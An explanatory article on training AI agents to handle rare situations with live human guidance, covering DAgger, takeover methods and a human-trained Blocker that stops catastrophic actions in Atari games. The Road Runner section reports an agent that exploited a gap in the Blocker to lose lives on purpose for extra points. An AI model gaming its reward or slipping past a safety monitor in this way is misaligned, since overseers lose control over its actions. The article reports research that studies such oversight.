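# Real-time human guidance for training AI agents to handle rare situations

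## Rare situations and three ways to teach an agent about them

In real-time human guidance, a person watches an AI agent act and steps in while it is still learning. An agent here is any program that chooses one action after another, such as one that controls a robot arm, drives a car or plays a video game. Much of the research goes under the names "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning" and "interactive imitation learning". In two older methods, people record examples of the task beforehand or write a formula that scores the agent's behaviour. Any of the three may produce an agent that copes with ordinary conditions. The choice between them matters more in rare situations, some of which are also where mistakes do the most harm.

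A robot arm is about to press a gear onto a shaft, but the gear has slipped and hangs at a tilt, half out of the gripper. If the arm carries on, it will jam the gear against the shaft. The engineers might have 200 recordings of people doing the job with a hand controller, but if the operator gripped the gear squarely in every one, none of them shows what to do with a tilted gear. They might instead have written a formula that gives 1 point when the gear sits on the shaft and 0 otherwise. The arm was already earning 0 before the slip, so the score can't guide the arm to a solution until it happens to find one. A formula that also gave points for bringing the gear closer to the shaft would reward pushing down on the jammed part. A person standing beside the robot can see the tilt. They can stop the arm, take the controls and set the gear down for a fresh grip, or press a key that marks the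 last movement as bad. Each of these responses produces a different kind of training data.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

All three methods train a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) write it as π(s, a), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A state is the agent's situation at one time step, and an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

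In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Somebody has to write the formula behind that number, and the work of writing and tuning it is reward engineering. Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state:

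V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The network that computes the estimate is called the critic. The value function lets a disaster late in an episode influence choices made well before it. If a tilted gear usually ends in a jam, and a jam loses points, the value of the tilted state falls, and then so does the value of the loose grip that led to it.

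Behaviour cloning needs no reward. People demonstrate the task while a computer records what they observe and do at each time step. The policy then learns to reproduce the person's action for each recorded observation, much as an image classifier learns to reproduce the labels on a set of photographs. This needs no trial runs, which are slow on a real robot and may break things. But the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the policy, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of work on robot hands.

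A second weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in an agent's training data and those it meets. The agent never copies the demonstrator exactly, and a small error leaves the gripper a few millimetres from anywhere the demonstrator put it. Because that position is unfamiliar, the next action is a little worse, and the arm drifts further away. DAgger, a well-known remedy, has an expert supply the right action for states the learner has reached.

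Ordinary demonstrations contain few such states because the people who make them are good at the task. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery from a mistake in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. A policy trained only on successes has no experience of missed grasps, slips or dropped objects. *DexTacWAM* (2026), a paper on robot hands with a sense of touch, reports this gap in its own training data.

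### Two kinds of rarity

A situation is rare but important when its probability is low and its cost is high enough that the product of the two still matters. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose the robot scratches a gear once in 20 episodes, at a cost of $1, and wrecks its own wrist joint once in 10,000, at a cost of $20,000. On average, the scratches cost 5 cents per episode and the wrecked joints cost $2, which is 40 times as much even though they happen 500 times less often.

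The tilted gear is a self-caused rare state, which demonstrations lack because only the agent's own mistakes lead to it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how robots recover from failure, gives a definition that closely fits this kind of state. The agent's own action must have produced the state, the goal must still be unmet, and the current plan must be insufficient to reach it, but some other sequence of actions must still lead to success. The test grades such states by what recovery requires. In the easiest cases, the arm can repeat a failed grasp or adjust to an object that has moved slightly. Recovery is harder when the arm must first put the object right, as when a failed grasp has knocked a bowl out of place, and hardest when the mistake has left another object in the way.

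An external rare event is a situation that the world seldom produces, whoever is acting. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, give the example of a gust of wind that rolls over a robot on rough ground. Their model splits the world's behaviour in two:

P(next | s, a) = ε · g(next | s) + (1 − ε) · f(next | s, a)

The left side is the probability of a given next state when the agent takes action a in state s. Most of the time the ordinary dynamics f apply, and the action matters. With a small probability ε, which can differ from state to state, the event happens and g alone determines the next state. The action a does not appear in g, so the agent cannot cause or prevent the gust at that step. Frank and colleagues also require such events to make a large difference to the value function.

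Real cases can mix the two. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, mention a car that misidentifies an unknown object. The object is part of the car's environment, and the misidentification is the car's error. The distinction is still useful because the way an engineer can get examples depends largely on it.

### How many episodes it takes to see a rare event

If an event has probability p in each episode, and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an event with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 200 demonstrations is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. A 95% chance requires at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 episodes, or about 30,000. At a minute per episode, that takes 500 hours of work and yields three examples on average, which is hardly enough to train a network.

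A clean record is also weak evidence that the event is rare. If 200 episodes pass without it, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1.5% per episode, which is 150 times the true rate in this example. The problem is far worse in driving, where Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, puts the average distance between fatal events at around 100 million miles for a self-driving car as safe as a human driver.

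Someone who supervises 200 training episodes has the same 2% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 external event as someone who records 200 demonstrations. The supervisor may handle the event well, but only if it occurs during those episodes.

With self-caused states, p depends on who is acting. A skilled operator might let the gear slip once in 10,000 attempts, and a half-trained policy once in ten. Someone who watches that policy for 20 episodes has an 88% chance of seeing a slip. The best argument for live guidance on rare situations is that the learner itself produces the examples, at a rate that no practical number of demonstrations could match. Slips do become rarer as the policy improves. Once it slips only once in 1,000 episodes, someone would have to watch about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a slip. Liu and Feng describe the same difficulty for cars, where better safety leaves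 fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

External events must come from another source, such as a simulator in which engineers can make them more common. Frank and colleagues do this by replacing the true probability ε with a larger one, ε̂, and then multiplying the learning target by ε/ε̂ whenever the event occurs. If the simulator produces gusts a thousand times too often, each gust counts for a thousandth as much, and a matching weight corrects the ordinary steps. The agent gets plenty of practice with gusts without learning to overestimate how often they occur. The method requires engineers to anticipate the event and know roughly how frequent it is.

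### Why a written reward can fail on rare cases

A reinforcement learning agent makes mistakes in training, so it needs no help to reach the rare states they cause. Whether it learns the right lesson there depends on the reward.

The designer may not have foreseen a rare state. Engineers usually write the reward before learning starts, and Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) observe in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that it must then be accurate for any state the agent might reach. This is hard to achieve before seeing the agent act. A person who guides the agent live can judge states as they arise.

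Or the designer may know the state well but be unable to write the judgement as a formula. An experienced fitter can feel when a gear is going on crooked, and most drivers can recognise a rude merge, but both are hard to express as a function of sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who often cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback on it.

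Even a correct formula can fail if the agent encounters the signal too rarely. Suppose the designer anticipated the wrecked wrist joint and set a penalty of 1,000 points for it. At each small training step, the algorithm uses a batch of recent experience to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network to raise the average reward. If the joint is wrecked once in 10,000 episodes and each batch contains 256 episodes, about 97% of the batches won't include the penalty.

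The ordinary episodes also add noise. Liu and Feng compare a plain average over all samples with one that sets every ordinary sample's contribution to zero. If the ordinary samples cancel out on average, both estimates are correct on average. If samples of both kinds also have gradients of similar size, the plain average has at least 1/ρ times the variance, where ρ is the share of rare samples. For ρ = 1/10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large. Both conditions hold only approximately in practice, and they hold best at the start of training. Discarding the ordinary data would reduce the noise, but someone first has to decide which data count as rare. Liu and Feng warn in their preprint that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs the near misses that the car handled well.

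Rare rewards cause the same trouble as rare penalties. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which a partner willing to cooperate appears with probability p at each step. At steps without one, the reward is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from them about how to treat a willing partner.

### What a watching person can do

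Live guidance is input that a person gives while watching an agent train, and that changes what the agent does or learns. The simplest form is to block an action. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a grid of squares in which the goal is worth +1 and a lava pit −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person intercepts the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or less. The agent cannot tell that a person intervened, so it treats the penalty as the result of its move. The record of a block consists of a state, a forbidden action and a penalty. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers can also use such records to train a classifier that takes over the blocking. The record does not include the right action. On a small grid the agent will soon find it, but a robot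 arm has many other movements to try.

In a takeover, or intervention, the person replaces the agent's action with their own. The person's actions are called corrections when they are kept as training data. Corrections resemble demonstrations, but they start from a state the agent got itself into, so they can cover the tilted gear. Hu and colleagues ask their operators to begin each takeover by returning the robot to a familiar state, then complete the current step of the task. With the gear, that means setting it down before pressing it on. Returning to a familiar state makes no progress on the task and may undo some, but it teaches the policy how to get a second try.

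*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that learn with human help, reviews several ways to use the record of a takeover. The policy can copy the person's actions, as in behaviour cloning, or a reinforcement learning algorithm can store them as experience alongside the agent's own. *BEE* (2026), another robotics paper, notes that storing the actions as experience gives the robot examples it would rarely come across by exploring alone. Another option is to ignore what the person did and treat the start of the takeover as a negative reward. This suits a clumsy helper, who only has to be right that something was going wrong. In a milder version of the takeover, the person adds a nudge to the agent's movement ("a bit further left") and leaves the rest to the policy.

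In evaluative feedback, the agent stays in control while a person watches and scores its actions, perhaps with one key for good and one for bad. Each record contains a state, an action and a number. The person must be able to judge the task, which is often easier than doing it. But a score carries little information. A score of "bad" when the agent slips does not identify the movement that would help, so the agent must explore more, which may be risky. In a related method, people choose which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. They usually judge recordings, so this is not strictly live guidance.

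All of this takes a person's attention. Liu et al. (2026) want to remove the person from the loop. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, they list fatigue, slow reactions and cost as limits on how long such training can run. One measure of the burden is the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person is in control. Papers count it differently. *Recova* (2026), a paper on robots that recover from failures, counts the share of episodes with any takeover. If a person holds the controls for 25 steps of every 500-step episode, the rate is 5% by the first count and 100% by the second.

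## DAgger: expert labels for situations the learner creates

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an expert labels the states that a half-trained policy gets itself into. A label is the action the expert would have taken in that state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the method, which runs in rounds:

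1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns to copy the recorded actions. So far this is behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task while a program records every state it visits.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
5. A new policy learns from the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

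The dataset only grows, so situations caused by an early mistake stay in it after the policy has stopped making that mistake. In some versions, the expert's action replaces the learner's at random steps, with a probability that shrinks each round. This helps avoid the early policies' worst mistakes, many of which lead to states that a better policy would never reach. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that performed best in validation.

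Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, on a floating track with open edges. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. The learner was a linear controller that computed steering from a weighted sum of pixel colours. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

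The second game, Super Mario Bros., gave a clear example of a rare state that the learner itself caused. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, where the planner had never been. Under DAgger the player also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those positions, and over the rounds the player learned to free itself.

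### Why the errors of a cloned policy compound

Let T be the number of steps in an episode, π* the expert's policy and π the learner's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under π. For cloning, let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The learner acts T times, with an average error probability of ε, so the probability of at least one wrong action in the episode is at most Tε. The other factor comes from what can follow the first mistake. The learner may end up in situations the demonstrations never covered, where a low ε guarantees nothing. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T.

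For DAgger, ε is the same probability averaged over the states that the learner visits. Imagine an episode in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Compare it with one in which the expert takes over a step earlier. The only difference is who chose action t. If the two would have chosen alike, the expected cost is the same. If not, it rises by at most u, the largest amount that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert acts from then on. Turning an episode run entirely by the expert into one run entirely by the learner takes T such swaps, and each adds at most u times the chance of disagreement at that step. The sum is

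J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the cloned policy has up to a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path and may then incur extra cost for up to 100 steps, so the bound on that cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. For the policy that achieves the same ε on the states it visits itself, with u = 1, the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the episode lasts 200 steps, the first bound rises to 40 and the second to 0.2.

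If putting down a tilted gear and picking it up again takes five steps, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If the mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. Labels on the learner's own states therefore help most with mistakes that an expert could undo.

The comparison also favours DAgger somewhat. An ε of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's states, which are more varied than the expert's. The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant that does not depend on T, and in a short episode that constant could outweigh the 0.1. The theorem also relies on a "no-regret" training procedure, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, notes that such a procedure helps only if some available policy can achieve a low error in the states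 the learner visits.

### What an average error hides

Both bounds depend on ε, which is an average over steps. Suppose a technician reaches into the robot's workspace in one of every 10,000 episodes, and the robot should stop at one of that episode's 100 steps. A policy that never stops for a hand makes one extra error per million steps, which raises its ε from 0.001 to 0.001001. If the resulting injury costs $500,000, the average cost is $50 per episode, but an engineer who monitors ε has almost no chance of noticing the problem.

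The inequality still holds in this case, but it isn't useful. Because u must be at least the cost of the worst single mistake, uTε comes to $500,000 × 100 × 0.001 = $50,000 per episode. That is a thousand times what the missing stop costs per episode, and uTε is nearly the same for a robot that does stop.

DAgger addresses rare states that the learner causes, but it gives no protection against harmful external events such as the technician's hand entering the workspace, because the learner's mistakes do not bring them about. If the hand appears once in 20 rounds of 100 episodes, the expert's label for it is one among 200,000, and a learner trained to minimise average error can get it wrong with almost no effect on that average.

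### The dispute over compounding errors

The T² in the cloning bound was for years a main theoretical argument for keeping an expert involved during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning can avoid it with the right loss, the quantity that training minimises. They use the logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models. It adds up ln(1/π(a|s)) over all the recorded steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action a in state s. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 for that step, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. With high probability, the resulting policy satisfies

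J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is expected total reward instead of cost. R is the most reward an episode can yield, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The episode length T does not appear. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing the task, R is 1 however long the task takes. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as in DAgger's bound.

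The proof bounds the chance that the learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and demonstrations alone can keep it low. In the older argument it could be as high as Tε, but Foster and colleagues bound it directly by a quantity that shrinks as n grows.

Their result requires that the expert's own policy be among those that training can choose from, and that the expert be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. It also requires that the total reward have a known range and that one set of network weights serve every step of the episode, as is usual in practice. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better on every task. They construct a task with two states and two actions in which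 any learner, with or without a live expert, falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to T/n.

In their tests on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall did not grow appreciably with episode length. The experts were neural networks, and the learners had the same architecture, so the first assumption held by design. It is much less likely to hold when the expert is a person. Someone standing beside a robot can see and hear things that its sensors miss, and no policy can copy a decision based on information it lacks. A weighted sum of pixel colours probably couldn't reproduce a human kart driver's decisions either. When no available policy matches the expert, the remaining error can again grow with episode length, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

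Foster and colleagues also describe tasks in which interaction helps for other reasons. In one, an episode has two steps, and the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern. A cloned policy has to learn that pattern, but with DAgger the learner can get the first step wrong and learn the much simpler correction at the second.

Robots add a further difficulty because their actions are usually continuous. A policy can press the same button as the expert, but it will never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that when a deterministic expert chooses continuous actions, a learner cannot attain the kind of accuracy that Foster and colleagues assume. They then construct tasks in which cloning does far worse than T², even though the expert acts smoothly and small disturbances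 die out by themselves. In these tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone makes errors in use that exceed the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, enough to turn a tenth of a millimetre into more than a metre.

The proof uses demonstrations that fit two possible systems. Each system has an expert who keeps it stable, but whose behaviour would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. A learner that does copy the expert has to guess which system it is in, and in one of the two its small errors compound. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a task, doing nothing and acting at random both ended with smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

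Exponential error growth can sometimes be avoided. In the same simulation, errors were smaller for diffusion policies, which draw each action from a learned distribution, and smaller still with action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough area around the expert's usual path. But when disturbances grow by themselves, as they do for a pole balanced on end, there are tasks in which no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth.

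Later work has concentrated on chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the error within a limit that does not grow with T. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that policies that decided at every step, but from an observation several steps old, performed about as well as chunked ones. This casts doubt on the usual explanation that chunking helps because it leaves fewer decisions per episode.

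These theorems rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict one another. The exponential result concerns specially built tasks, and the walking figure, which also had continuous actions, showed no similar effect. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a "Goldilocks" range of moderately difficult tasks, too hard for plain cloning but still feasible, in which engineers can correct distribution shift if a single wrong step is recoverable. On this evidence, the case for live labels is strongest when mistakes can be undone and either the policy cannot fully copy the expert or the system amplifies small errors. None of this helps with the technician's hand, because an event that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of disagreement, however badly the learner handles it.

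### Labelling without control

The bounds assume that the expert's labels are correct, but correct labels are hard for people to give. In the simplest version of DAgger, a person moves a joystick that has no effect while the learner drives. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem for a pilot labelling a small drone's flight among trees. The pilot got no feedback from the commands, so the researchers drew a line on the camera image that moved left or right with the joystick. The pilot also had to react to the drone's sometimes unexpected movements. If it suddenly turned towards a tree, the pilot's command to turn the other way was recorded a moment too late.

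Sharing control creates other problems. When control switches at random between the person and the learner, the person feels a lag between moving the controls and the machine responding, according to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). People who sense that they have only partial control tend to overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting.

Such errors may cancel the benefit of labelling the learner's own states. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) reports that these labels can produce better policies than ordinary demonstrations when the model is simple, like the kart's controller. With deep networks and enough data, ordinary demonstrations may work just as well.

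### Letting the person choose when to take over

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, replaces step-by-step labelling with takeovers. The learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's recovery actions enter the dataset. These labels should be better than step-by-step ones because people give them while driving.

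Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Training for every policy began with 10,000 cloned actions, and each later round added at most 2,000 labels. In the road tests, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The test covered only five arrangements of obstacles, and the researchers treat the result as a reason for further trials.

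The takeovers can also be used to warn of risky states. The learner consists of several networks, and their disagreement about an action is used as a measure of doubt. Kelly and colleagues set a threshold by averaging the doubt recorded at the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that started in states below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as runs that started above it. The method requires someone who can recognise danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't.

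HG-DAgger discards the data from when the learner drives on its own, so the policy learns to recover from bad situations but isn't directly trained to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses this data. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the person leaves the learner alone while its driving is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. Steps well before a takeover therefore count as good enough, even if the person would have acted differently. The last few steps before the takeover count as bad, and the person's own actions serve as examples to copy.

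From these data the learner trains a function Q(s, a), which assigns a cost to action a in state s, and it always takes the action with the lowest cost. Training pushes Q towards three conditions, in which B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for a good-enough action
- Q(s, a) > B for a bad action
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) when the person chose a, for every other action a′

Each violation adds to the loss in proportion to its size. With B = 0, a good-enough action with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3, and one with a cost of −2 adds nothing. The learner doesn't have to match the person's choice at every step of a smooth drive, and the loss penalises it for drifting towards a wall, even before it gets there.

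Spencer and colleagues tested the method with a real one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. They chose the turn because cutting the corner caused a crash but barely changed the measurements from which the car computed its costs. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to make the turn reliably without collisions after 1,120 steps, of which a human controlled 311, or about a minute of driving. A car trained by cloning still could not do so after 1,680 steps of demonstration.

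HG-DAgger needed even less help, 223 steps out of 560, but its final policy weaved. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to a dataset made up mostly of abrupt recoveries. In simulation, where a program played the expert, Expert Intervention Learning also needed less expert help than HG-DAgger. On the real car its advantage was smoothness, and the evidence comes from one corner and a driver told to intervene as consistently as possible.

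In the simulation, an expert who took over too early kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and one who took over too late gave it too few corrections. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how interventions come about, so that both a takeover and its absence provide information about the learner's actions. They report that a policy can learn from just a handful of takeovers with this model.

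The expert's consistency also matters. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) includes a test in a car-racing game with an expert program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. A tired or distracted person could cause the same problem. If the technician reaches in while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the dataset will record the robot's failure to stop as good enough.

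## A human overseer who blocks catastrophic actions in Atari games

DAgger and its successors let the learner make mistakes so that an expert can show it how to recover. That doesn't work when even the first mistake is unacceptable, such as a robot arm hitting a technician. Someone has to block the action every time an untrained agent tries it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could do this for a few hours and then hand the job to a neural network.

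*Trial without Error* presents a method called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and tests it on three Atari games. HIRL builds on the blocking scheme that Abel and colleagues illustrated with a lava pit. Abel and colleagues used a computer program in place of the human overseer, while in *Trial without Error* two of the researchers watched the agents themselves.

### From the person to the Blocker

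At each time step, the agent observes a state s and proposes an action a. Before the action reaches the game, the person decides whether it is catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car that is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, while driving too slowly is only poor performance. There is no written definition of the forbidden actions, so they are whichever ones the person blocks.

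- If the action is safe, the game receives a and the agent receives the usual reward R(s, a).
- If the action is catastrophic, the game receives a safe action a* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward R(s, a*).

In both cases a program stores the state, the proposed action and a yes-or-no label. These labels train the Blocker, a classifier that predicts from the game image whether the person would have blocked the proposed action. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

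In the experiments, the person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed to a speed a human could follow. The researchers then paused the game to train the Blocker. After that, the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker in place of the human overseer.

If the Blocker stops a harmless action, the agent loses a little practice, but if it lets a catastrophic one through, the method has failed. The Blocker scores each action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

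The safe replacement was simpler. In Pong it was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to keep choosing until the Blocker accepted an action.

### Catastrophes that a last-second move can prevent

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, and researchers normally let their agents die millions of times, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the agent must not move its paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect its ship. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote that chases it.

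All three outcomes are "locally avoidable", meaning that the right move just beforehand prevents them. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, it may be too late to save the point.

The restriction makes the overseer's job much easier. They only have to see the danger coming and know one move that averts it, which takes no skill at the game. The restriction also makes the labels easier to learn from, because the blocked action is the one that would have caused the damage. If the cause lay hundreds of frames earlier, the overseer would have to work out which move was responsible, and the Blocker would have to learn to do the same.

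Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second, but a fast one can't, so the overseer would have to recognise the danger some time before the crash. The Atari results provide little evidence about dangers that must be recognised this early.

### No catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained with HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Their scores rose faster than those of agents that received penalties without blocking, even though blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's moves, which might have made learning harder.

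The Pong Blocker also protected agents that had played no part in its training. Some had different network designs, and one used a different learning algorithm. Another had earlier trained on a version of Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, so a few hours of one person's time could protect many later agents. It helped that the concept was simple. The bottom of the screen is always in the same place, and a network with two small image-processing layers was enough to recognise it.

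In Space Invaders, each episode normally starts with the ship on the left. Once the person had blocked some shots at the left barrier, the agent kept to the far left, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. The Blocker would have had no examples of shots at those barriers, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting them would have taken 70 hours of labelling. They therefore started some episodes with the ship in the centre or on the right. They could do this only because they already knew which examples were missing.

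### Road Runner and the gap in the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it can on the harder Level 2. Earlier agents had learned this strategy, and the Blocker was meant to prevent it.

The death rate stayed low for a long time, but after 16 million frames it climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed this because the screen looks unusual when the Road Runner is in that position. The Blocker had its own distribution shift, since it was trained on examples from a beginner and was then applied to a much more practised player.

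The game's scoring made the gap worse. If a Blocker misses 1% of forbidden actions and those actions earn nothing, the agent has no reason to repeat them. In Road Runner, the agent scored points from deaths the Blocker failed to prevent, so reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the actions that led to them, until many of its attempts were of the kind the Blocker missed. The Pong agent that tended to enter the forbidden zone was a milder test, because its rewards for going there had come in earlier training.

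Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The original Blocker had reduced deaths by a factor of only 2.5, from 0.005 per frame without oversight. Because the correction added no new frames, the unfamiliar corner was probably not the whole explanation for the earlier deaths, and the Blocker had also learned some wrong lessons from the bad labels.

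The result was still far from zero. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent dies about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

### Why a large penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, punishing catastrophes without blocking them. A person blocked the agent at first, as in HIRL. After that the agent could cause catastrophes but was penalized for each one. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. In Space Invaders the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

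The agent's catastrophe rate fell far below that of an agent without oversight, but it did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games. Ideally, the agent would cause a few catastrophes, learn from them and stop.

The likely reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. The same weights determine the agent's response to every situation, so an update that improves its play at the top of the screen can also change what it does near the bottom. While the agent still enters the forbidden zone, the penalties correct such changes. Once it has learned to stay out, the penalties stop and its new experience no longer reinforces the lesson, so it eventually tries the forbidden action again.

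Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had shown the same cycle in a very simple game. A player on a slope moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent quickly learned to turn back before falling, but with more training it ended up always moving right and fell off.

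That agent learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws its training batches. Lipton and colleagues explain that a large penalty stops working once the bad episodes have dropped out of the buffer. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because the falls become a tiny share of the data and, as with the wrecked wrist joint, hardly any training batch includes one.

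Saunders and colleagues looked for direct evidence of forgetting in Pong. An agent that had mastered the game under HIRL still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, although the Blocker stopped it. These attempts could have been chance, because the policy chooses actions at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, so it sometimes takes an unlikely one. Continued training could also have caused them. To separate these explanations, the researchers made the agent always take its top-rated action, set the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) to zero, or did both. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

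| How the agent chooses | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

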